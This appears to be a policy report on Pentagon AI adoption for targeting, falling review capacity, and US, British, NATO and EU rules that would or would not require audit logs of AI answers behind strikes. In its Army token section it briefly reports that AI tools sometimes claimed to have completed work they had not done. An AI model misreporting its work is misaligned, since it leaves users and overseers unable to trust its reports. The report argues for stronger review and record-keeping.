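There is a good argument that digital targeting makes investigations easier, because software can automatically log who opened a file, how old it was and whether a warning appeared. A phone call or a conversation over a briefing slide leaves little evidence unless someone records it. In the Minab case, officials could tell reporters that commanders had bypassed specific warnings. This would have been much harder to establish if an analyst had only mentioned over the phone how old the data was.

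The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the best evidence from the Kunduz and Kabul strikes was already digital. MSF's record of its phone calls was more useful than a data link that had failed. Investigators also need access to the evidence, and a perfect log that only a few officers can open may add less to public understanding than footage from one security camera in an aid worker's office.

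The opposing argument is that software can spread one error across more decisions than an inquiry can trace. Feldstein told O'Connor that design flaws can easily lead to "outsized problems" because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies current tasks can speed up such errors.

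In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases staff used to check the target still listed its old address, so several checks confirmed the same error. AI can make this problem worse by turning one outdated entry into many fluent summaries that look like independent evidence.

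How well an inquiry can trace an error depends on the kind of error. An old database entry has a number, so staff can search for everything that used it. Suppose 5 percent of the 13,000 targets in Iran had warnings about old intelligence. Staff would then have 650 targets to recheck. At four hours each, 22 people working 12-hour shifts could finish in ten days, which is far less work than reading the whole log.

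An error in a model is harder to find. If a language model tends to leave out reports that contradict the majority, the omissions will be scattered across unrelated targets, and no single log entry will show the pattern. Investigators would have to test the model on past cases and then check every strike that relied on it. They could not identify some of those strikes if analysts had copied the model's summaries without linking back to them.

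The evidence therefore favors digital targeting for reconstructing a single strike, if the military saves the log and investigators can read it. For errors across a campaign, the advantage depends on how well the records are linked and whether anyone looks beyond the strike that made the news. A 15-6 officer assigned to Minab investigates what happened at one school. Finding out whether the same bypassed warnings led to strikes on other wrongly labeled buildings would normally take a separate order and many more staff. Lewis considers this kind of checking more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because without it a military can't tell if its tools are making things better or worse.

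## What happens when AI use is pushed and measured faster than review grows?

Finding out whether AI tools make strikes better or worse takes staff, time and a superior who wants the answer. But since January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders have mostly asked how fast the department is adopting AI and how many people use it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this policy on January 9 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins," it tells officials to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment."

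The memo doesn't define alignment. In AI research, the word means that a system does what people intend. If Hegseth used it that way, he accepted in advance that some tools would act in ways people didn't intend. He could also have meant agreement between offices, which would make the remark a more ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

### What the January memo measures

The memo launches seven projects. Agent Network, the one closest to targeting, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the attack. Another is GenAI.mil, the general-purpose AI platform.

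The Pentagon's AI office must set measures of deployment speed for all seven projects and report on them every month. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how they affect the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on those usage and impact measures, so a program manager whose tool attracts few users risks losing funding. Commands face similar pressure, because exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI will go to the Pentagon's budget analysts for review.

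The memo does not call for error rates, review times or the share of decisions with complete records. "Mission impact" could include all three, but the memo leaves the AI office to define the term.

Hegseth also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements," meaning those not imposed by an act of Congress. The memo requires the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring.

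Much of the review process for strikes is set by Pentagon rules rather than statute, including the Joint Chiefs' instructions on target development and collateral damage, the directive on war crimes, and the instruction on civilian harm. The board can't waive the Federal Records Act or exempt US forces from the law of war. The memo doesn't say that the board may change targeting rules, and its examples concern the fielding of technology. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell which rules it has waived.

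The AI office must arrange for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, which could also affect testing. Checking 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which two people could manage in that time. Testing a model this thoroughly for ten different tasks would take about 16 people four weeks, and they would have to repeat the work for the next model. The military could therefore meet the deadline, but only with a standing team of testers.

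The Pentagon has set deadlines for traceable financial records. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a second memo issued the same day. The memo supports a clean financial audit of the whole department for fiscal 2028 and requires progress reports every 45 days until the new data systems are fully operational. The firm expects contractors to face more demands for logging and for traceable AI-assisted decisions as a result. The AI strategy sets no comparable deadline for strike records.

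### Is there a target for AI use?

The memo's public text sets no target for the number of users, prompts or tokens. Its numbers concern speed, such as the 30-day target for new models, and access, such as the promise of leading models for three million personnel. The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain other targets.

AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, writes that leaders want 75 percent of personnel to use the tools every month by fiscal 2027. It gives no source, and no public official document is known to confirm the figure.

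Encouragement to use AI, by contrast, has been constant. When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, staff who logged in saw a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether hackers had got into their computers. A Pentagon poster pictured in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* "highly encouraged" employees to use the tool.

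Hegseth was more direct, writing in a letter quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, "I expect every member of the department to log in." Even without a quota, a junior officer may find it hard to tell the secretary's expectation from an order. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that the AI office set up to speed adoption, which has already worked with the 82nd Airborne Division.

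### Counting users

The growth of GenAI.mil has been rapid, but officials have counted it in several ways.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People in the department who used AI |
| Early February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users of GenAI.mil |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| Late June | 1.6 million | People who had ever used GenAI.mil |
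| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| Late September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The last figure comes from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). It conflicts with the figure above it, which *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) attributes to James Mazol, a senior research official. The platform can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history. One of the officials may have used old data, or one may have counted accounts while the other counted people.

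The daily figures differ even more. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. Three months later, Mazol estimated that about half a million did so "pretty much every day."

The number of prompts suggests most people use the platform lightly. In an announcement about a software move that took effect on June 26, the Department of War said 1.6 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 56 per person, or roughly two a week. Half a million people sending one prompt each working day would produce about 60 million in the same period. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much work depends on AI, yet it is the figure officials most often announce.

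These are mostly office tools. According to DefenseScoop, Michael gave writing a job description as an example of a simple use and told the Hudson Institute that he was talking about "the average employee," not staff at Central Command. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond when leaders promote and count AI use, but not of how targeting staff behave.

Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, describes anecdotal reports of employees who used AI for almost everything, including checking the weather, after their employers pushed them to use it. A wasted query in an office costs a little money, but if a military headquarters rewarded AI use, staff could add AI summaries to target folders that didn't need them, giving reviewers more text to check.

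### The Army runs out of tokens

When the Army introduced its version of Ask Sage, it offered 30 free days to encourage adoption, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn’t* (Weisberger, 2026) reports that the Army later sent staff reminders to use the service. In May 2026, the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens. The token pool was empty by mid-June, and limits returned.

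The Army had a reasonable purpose in pushing AI use. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* explains that the Army wanted to learn where AI improved productivity, which required people to try it in many kinds of work. But the earlier limits had hardly restrained anyone, because users who ran out of tokens automatically got more.

The published figures are not quite consistent. TechRadar reports that an annual pack contains 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 per employee per month. At that rate, one pack would last 42 people a year, so the Army presumably had many packs. The monthly allowance is also less than the 250,000 tokens a heavy user can use in a day.

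One employee complained that the tools sometimes reported finishing work they hadn't done. These false reports still use tokens, and a usage metric would count them as adoption.

Rationing creates a different risk, because someone with few tokens left may skip a second query that would have checked the first answer against its sources. The same could happen on a larger scale if computing power runs short. Tests and automated checks need the same computers as everyday use, and a command under pressure might cut the checks first. Stanley told a conference in September that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this was frightening, mainly because there wasn't enough capacity.

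### Fewer people to check

While use grew, the Pentagon cut or left vacant many of the posts that help it find out whether its technology works.

The operational test office assesses whether new systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected that the changes would save $300 million a year.

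By February 2026, the test office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programs in one fast-track acquisition route. The office's staff warned the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing. These programs cover many kinds of equipment, so the figure doesn't show how many AI tools went untested.

The office that oversees responsible use of AI is much smaller. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing another GAO review, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February. The wider AI office also lost senior leaders and technical staff in 2025, and budget documents show that its chief technology officer's post "no longer exists," according to DefenseScoop.

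| Body | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | 126 authorized civilian posts | 30 authorized civilian posts |
| Responsible AI office | 10 authorized posts | 3 of them filled |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 people | 1 person |
| Judge advocates reviewing strikes | Not public | Not public |

The rows mix counts of authorized posts with counts of people, and the responsible AI figure reflects vacancies rather than a cut. None of the first three bodies approves each target. The shortage of testers mainly affects what reviewers know about their tools. In the West Point experiment, cadets relied more on an adviser when they read that it had been extensively tested. That extra reliance is sensible only if the testing was done.

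The best-documented changes for military lawyers concern leadership. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. That September, he approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges. It isn't clear whether any of those who went would otherwise have reviewed strikes. The dismissals could matter more than the reassignments if lawyers at a headquarters concluded that an objection might end their careers, but no public data can show whether they did.

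President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The office kept its legal powers, and outsiders can't easily tell from its headcount whether it has become less willing to open difficult cases.

The Pentagon may not know the effects of its civilian staff cuts. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the GAO found the department had no plan to review them. The law requires an analysis of the impact before such cuts.

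### AI-drafted reports to Congress

Congress relies heavily on the Pentagon's own reports to oversee the department. The number Congress requires rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. Michael said staff could load the papers for such a report into GenAI.mil and get a draft in five hours instead of 200.

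Another official, Jacob Glassman, said he had asked a short-staffed team to produce a report with the platform. About a week later, the team returned with what it called the best report it had written in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, and the only assessment of its quality came from the team that wrote it.

If each of the 1,400 reports would have taken 200 hours without AI and took five with it, AI would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 140 full-time employees. Using a tenth of that time for review would give each report almost 20 hours. But if five hours is all the time spent on a report, one person could barely read 300 pages of source material once, and would have no time to compare it with the draft.

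A report on civilian harm could go wrong the same way as the Building 12 summary. A draft might accurately describe the allegations a command accepted but omit a group of allegations it never assessed. Members of Congress would have no reason to ask about the missing cases. There is no public evidence that staff have used AI for reports on civilian harm or targeting. If they do, keeping the prompts and sources with the final report would let auditors look for omissions.

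The Pentagon has published no error rates or quality assessments for GenAI.mil (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). This leaves usage as the main public measure of success.

### Less information after the name change

In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The Pentagon's AI office then became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not change existing AI regulations, and Stanley said programs would continue without interruption.

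But the office now publishes less about itself. Its website names fewer officials than it used to, and the Pentagon did not give Vincent an updated organization chart in November. DefenseScoop had reported in August that Colonel Molly Solsbury had been appointed Maven's director, but an anonymous source said that she no longer held the post and that several other senior posts were vacant.

The January memo called for "single accountable leaders" for its projects. For now, though, a congressional investigator who wanted to know who approved a change to Maven's warnings would first have to find out who was running the program when the change was made. Reorganizations are normal, and the Pentagon may publish the names later.

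### The case for moving fast

Officials have serious reasons for moving quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has argued that the department used too little AI in the past and must now integrate it rapidly. Asked about calls to slow AI development, Stanley said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

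Delay can also lead to deaths. A missile launcher that escapes because analysts took an hour to identify it may fire on a city or a base that night. Slow fielding of software can do harm too. Software that compared coordinates with the no-strike list could have stopped the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, and forces must operate without such a check while it waits for approval.

This argument is strongest for moving targets and for tools that catch errors. It is weaker for buildings that have stood in the same place for years, where an extra day of checking usually does little harm. It also supports hiring more reviewers, since a larger staff can check a launcher faster. The memo compares the risks of speed and delay without distinguishing between these cases.

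Officials add that existing rules still apply. Michael said that the policies on GenAI.mil were clear, that there were "guardrails," and that the rules for using a web browser also applied to AI. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. For targeting, the law of war has not changed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the memo does not mention ethical AI use but also does not explicitly rescind the department's preference for meaningful human control. It warns that commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

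The browser comparison works for misuse, because a rule can forbid staff from pasting secret material into an unclassified chatbot and software can enforce it. But an analyst can follow every rule and still receive an AI summary that leaves out a clinic, and rules about permitted use can't be used to measure how often that happens.

### Reporting review alongside use

The Pentagon could add review figures to its existing monthly reporting system. The most useful ones would each be reported beside a measure of use or speed, so that a program could not improve one by neglecting the other without being noticed.

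| Measure of use or speed | Review figure to report with it | How staff could distort the review figure |
|---|---|---|
| Targets processed with AI | Share of strikes with complete, linked records | Filling required fields with standard text |
| Time from detection to strike | Review time for targets with contradictory sources | Leaving folders open while doing other work |
| Number of users | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Planting only obvious errors |
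| Days from a model's release to its use | Share of the model's tasks that testers checked first | Testing only easy tasks |
| Number of AI agents | Share of warnings about old intelligence that staff resolved before a strike | Raising the threshold for a warning |

The first is probably the easiest to introduce. "Complete" would need a fixed definition, such as a file that lets an outsider find the sources, any AI answers and model versions, the legal advice and the approval. The file for a strike that involved no AI could be complete without an AI log, but it would have to state that no AI was used.

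At the pace of the Iran campaign, a command would have about 10,000 targets a month. Auditors could check a random sample of 300 files. If 285 were complete, they would estimate that 95 percent of all the files were complete, give or take about 2.5 points, and that about 500 of the month's targets probably lacked a full record. At an hour per file, two people could check the sample in a month.

The planted errors matter because a complete record can still describe a bad decision. Someone outside the unit should choose them. Among commands that reject few targets, one that catches most planted errors is in a better position than one that catches none.

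Most of these figures are percentages or times, so the Pentagon could probably publish some of them for a whole campaign without revealing a target or a tactic. It could give Congress the rest in classified form. The figures' effect would depend on whether funding is tied to them. The January memo ties future funding mainly to usage and mission impact, and a program manager will pay more attention to incomplete records if they can also reduce the program's budget.

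## Which rules would require an AI audit trail?

The Pentagon can report how many strike files are complete only if a rule defines a complete file. No known published US rule requires the file to include an AI system's inputs and outputs. Some existing rules partly address this gap, and Congress is considering others that would go further. These rules and proposals differ in what must be recorded, which systems they cover, when the duty starts and who may read the records.

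### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and published the latest public version in January 2023. The directive requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that this does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate alone.

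Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process for an urgent military need. The approvals should leave a record of who accepted the design and on what evidence. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, one of which calls for a system's methods, data and documentation to be auditable. None of these provisions expressly requires a log of what the software showed an officer on a particular occasion.

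The directive's limited scope is a bigger problem. It would normally require both approvals for a drone that chooses its own targets, but probably neither for software that proposes a thousand buildings as cruise missile targets, because a person orders each strike and the software is arguably not a weapon system.

A revised Directive 3000.09 may already exist. President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, as part of a push to speed up military AI adoption (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memorandum told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep up with the technology and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

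The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so it isn't clear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the work without releasing it. Congress should know which, because the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The published accounts of the memorandum do not mention logs or decision-support systems, so even a revision finished on time might have left both out.

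### What the 2026 defense act requires

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes almost every year. Two provisions of the 2026 act come closest to addressing AI records.

Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to create a team to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the ethics principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues add that it must cover development documentation and that the level of assessment should depend on the risk of the intended use.

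The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, which is 22 months after the Minab strike. The January memo calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release, so some assessments could describe models that the Pentagon has already replaced or is about to replace.

A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, not counting systems still in research or testing. Maven easily qualifies. But a tool used by only 40 targeting specialists might not, even if it influenced more strikes than an office assistant with 50,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the threshold could exclude some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles.

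A good assessment could still help an investigator. If testers had found that a model often left contrary reports out of its summaries, the result would show that the Pentagon knew, or should have known, about the risk. But the investigator couldn't tell from it which reports the model left out before a particular strike.

Section 1061 of the act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. These notices give Congress a useful record of when an autonomous weapon skipped the normal review, but they don't cover software that never needed the review. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

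Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the Pentagon is meeting the act's deadlines. Another section required it to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether it had done so, and the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Section 1533 is better in this respect because it requires briefings to the committees within 30 days of major milestones.

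### The House version of the 2027 bill

The May subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policies within a year of enactment. Under section 1513, the new policies would also have to govern AI decision-support systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The text names operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack.

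In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." He said conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Investigators can interview planners but not software, so they would have to rely more on logs for evidence.

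The word "intended" could leave a gap. Maven's targeting tools clearly fall within the definition. GenAI.mil is a general-purpose platform, so its managers could argue that nobody intended it to influence attacks, even if an analyst used it to summarize reports for a target folder. A definition based on how staff use a system would close this gap.

The updated policies would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability," but the bill doesn't define those terms. The Pentagon could decide that a system is auditable if it records who logged in and when, or it could require a record of every prompt, source document and answer. Either policy would arguably comply, but only the second would let an investigator find a missing report.

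Congress would receive a progress report after 180 days and then reports at least twice a year through 2032, listing which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. Those reports would help lawmakers see whether the policy was having any effect, but the bill does not give Congress the logs.

Section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI incidents. An incident could be unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, or a near miss that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Staff and contractors could not be punished just for reporting an incident in good faith. A designated official would look for patterns. The most serious incidents would require a corrective plan and proof that the fixes were in place before use of the system continued. Congress would get an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031.

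The program must also include a way to get "timely access" to relevant logs. This requirement would not help the official if a command had deleted the logs before anyone reported an incident.

A third provision, section 1512, would write the 30-day goal for new models into law and create a registry of each AI system's version history and performance. An investigator could use the registry to find out which version was available on the night of a strike. The section covers central platforms that serve many parts of the department, but not those built for a single program or mission. GenAI.mil would be covered, and Maven might be too, now that the Pentagon is extending it to supply and budget data.

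These section numbers changed as the bill moved forward. In the version the committee reported in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 1502 covers incident reporting, section 1523 includes the registry, and section 1524 covers the policy update. It also adds a pilot program on attributing human authorization for "consequential actions" and a report on the Minab school investigation. The pilot could produce better evidence of who approved an action, which is only part of what an investigator needs.

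Basumallik and colleagues quote a passage from a House markup that does not appear in the May text. It calls for procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. Such procedures would make it harder for a strike file to name only an organization, but naming a person would not establish what information that person had.

### The Senate's approach

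The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this version would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Much of the language comes from proposals by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Senate text covers the rules for autonomous weapons in much more detail than the House text and leaves the Pentagon less room to lower the standard.

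A rule about human judgment is hard to enforce without evidence of how people exercised that judgment. If an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, only a log would show whether they had opened the sources. A strict Senate rule could therefore push the Pentagon to keep better records, but requiring people to exercise judgment does not by itself require them to document it.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate, more explicit bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in the Senate on June 2. It would classify AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including software that combines intelligence or recommends targets, as "high-consequence." A senior official would have to approve each such application in writing before it went into operation, after ensuring that it could be audited and that its logs and retained records were "sufficient to support oversight,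 investigation, and after-action review."

A log that lists only user names would not be sufficient to investigate a wrong summary, so the Pentagon would find it harder to claim that it had complied with the Gillibrand bill. The bill also says that the people accountable for a decision should be able to see the information behind significant AI outputs, as far as is technically feasible.

The bill also has weaknesses. It doesn't specify how long the Pentagon must keep the logs, and its requirements apply "as appropriate to the application." Approval comes before deployment, so the bill may not cover tools already in use, such as Maven. Its notices to Congress would describe the application, its testing and its safeguards, but wouldn't include the log. As a standalone bill, it would probably need to become part of a larger one to pass.

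### Where the 2027 bill stands

The annual defense bill usually passes, but this year's has run into opposition to the war in Iran. A vote to open debate on the Senate version failed 50–46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and senators moved to take it up again on July 27. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version 216–212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed.

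The House also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill before sending the package to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him, and Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it. The dispute is unrelated to AI logs but could delay them.

No compromise text of the 2027 defense authorization bill appears to have become public by early December, so there is no final wording yet. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the authorization bill by its Senate number. Negotiators could keep the House's language on auditability, define it or drop it.

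*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate versions as reflecting, in many ways, lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. If Congress enacted the House's policy update at the end of December 2026, the Pentagon would have until the end of December 2027 to write the rules.

### Britain, NATO and international commitments

The United Kingdom's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defense, not only in weapons. It makes project teams document a system's design, data, testing and risks, and it gives senior officers responsibility for them. This should produce a fuller history of the system than the US directive requires for decision-support software. The documents mainly cover the system itself, though,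 so a British investigator would still need a record of each use.

NATO has included "explainability and traceability" among its principles for responsible AI since 2021. Under this principle, AI applications should be understandable and open to review, but the details are left to NATO bodies and member states. The public principles set no retention period for prompts. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so it now has to decide what traceability means for a target recommendation.

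The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. One of its commitments is that defense personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind military AI. The declaration is not legally binding and does not extend this access to anyone outside a state's own defense establishment.

A UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024 affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and discussions have continued since. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have focused on systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, which leaves out most decision-support tools. Neither process has created a duty to log AI answers.

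The European Union's AI Act has the most concrete logging rule, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Once the relevant duties apply, civilian systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must produce automatic logs, which companies must generally keep for at least six months. The act sets no such requirement for a system used only for military targeting, so a European military's records of proposed targets may be less complete than an employer's records of rejected applicants.

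Copying the six-month minimum would not be enough for strike records. The Minab investigation was still unpublished after nearly nine months, and reporters or survivors may raise an allegation years after a strike.

### Would any of these rules have preserved the log?

The investigator of the Building 12 strike needed a record showing that the model had received the report about the clinic and left it out of its answer. The table shows whether each rule would have required someone to keep that record, assuming every rule was in force on the night of the strike.

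| Rule | Closest record it would create | Who could read it | Would the log have to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Approval file for an autonomous weapon | Senior Pentagon officials | No |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Assessment of the AI system | Pentagon staff, with briefings for Congress | No |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice of a waiver | Defense committees | No |
| 2027 House bill, policy update | Whatever the Pentagon decides auditability requires | Pentagon staff, with progress reports to Congress | Only if the Pentagon chose to require it |
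| 2027 House bill, incident reporting | Incident report, with any surviving logs | A designated official, with annual summaries for Congress | No |
| Gillibrand bill | Log sufficient for an investigation | Not specified | Probably, if the bill covered the tool |
| JSP 936 | History of the system's design and testing | Ministry of Defence staff | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Automatic log | Companies and regulators | No, because of the military exclusion |

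The incident program is circular because staff would need the log to discover that AI had contributed to the mistake. If they had only the target folder, they would probably blame the old database and see no AI incident to report.

Minab would raise another difficulty, because if Maven correctly displayed a wrong entry, the Pentagon could say the software had worked as designed. The House text partly addresses this by including a "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component in its definition of an AI vulnerability. A stale database that feeds Maven could reasonably count. A commander's decision to bypass a warning about that database would be harder to fit into either definition, although it may have mattered more.

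Adding a short definition of auditability to the House bill would help investigators more than most of these provisions. The definition could require the Pentagon to save the prompt, the sources supplied, the answer displayed, the model version and the user's response, link them to the target's number, and keep them as long as the strike file. It could also give the inspector general access, so that someone outside the command responsible for the strike could read the log.

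### Would detailed rules slow fielding or age too quickly?

Officials and former officers worry that Congress will write rules that outlast their usefulness. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum." But he warned that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily, and that loosening them quickly enough as the technology improved would be a challenge.

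Bender's concern applies more to limits on use than to record-keeping. A rule that bans a model from ranking targets until it passes a certain test could become absurd when better models arrive, but a requirement to keep a record of what the software received and displayed would have made sense in 2012 and still does. Logging text adds little delay, and under the House text, the Pentagon need not suspend any operation while it writes the new policy.

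Approval requirements are more likely to cause delay. The Gillibrand bill would require an official at or above the under secretary level to approve each high-consequence application. If every model update needed a new signature, one office could delay tools that catch errors as well as tools that find targets. In extraordinary circumstances, the bill would allow notice to Congress up to 48 hours after deployment, but it would still require approval.

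Even a simple logging rule has drawbacks. Connecting databases with different owners and classification levels could delay a new tool more than the logging itself would. A complete log of a headquarters' questions would also be valuable to foreign spies, because it would reveal what the staff did not know. Strong encryption and separate keys would reduce this risk, which a military without a log would not face.

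Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could add a sunset clause so that they expire after a year or two unless lawmakers renew them. This would force Congress to revisit rules that no longer fit. A sunset clause would suit a technical list of log fields, which may need new entries as agents take on more steps. Applying one to the duty to keep logs would be risky, because an impasse like this year's could let that duty lapse. The law could instead make the duty permanent and leave the list of fields to Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth already has to review every year.
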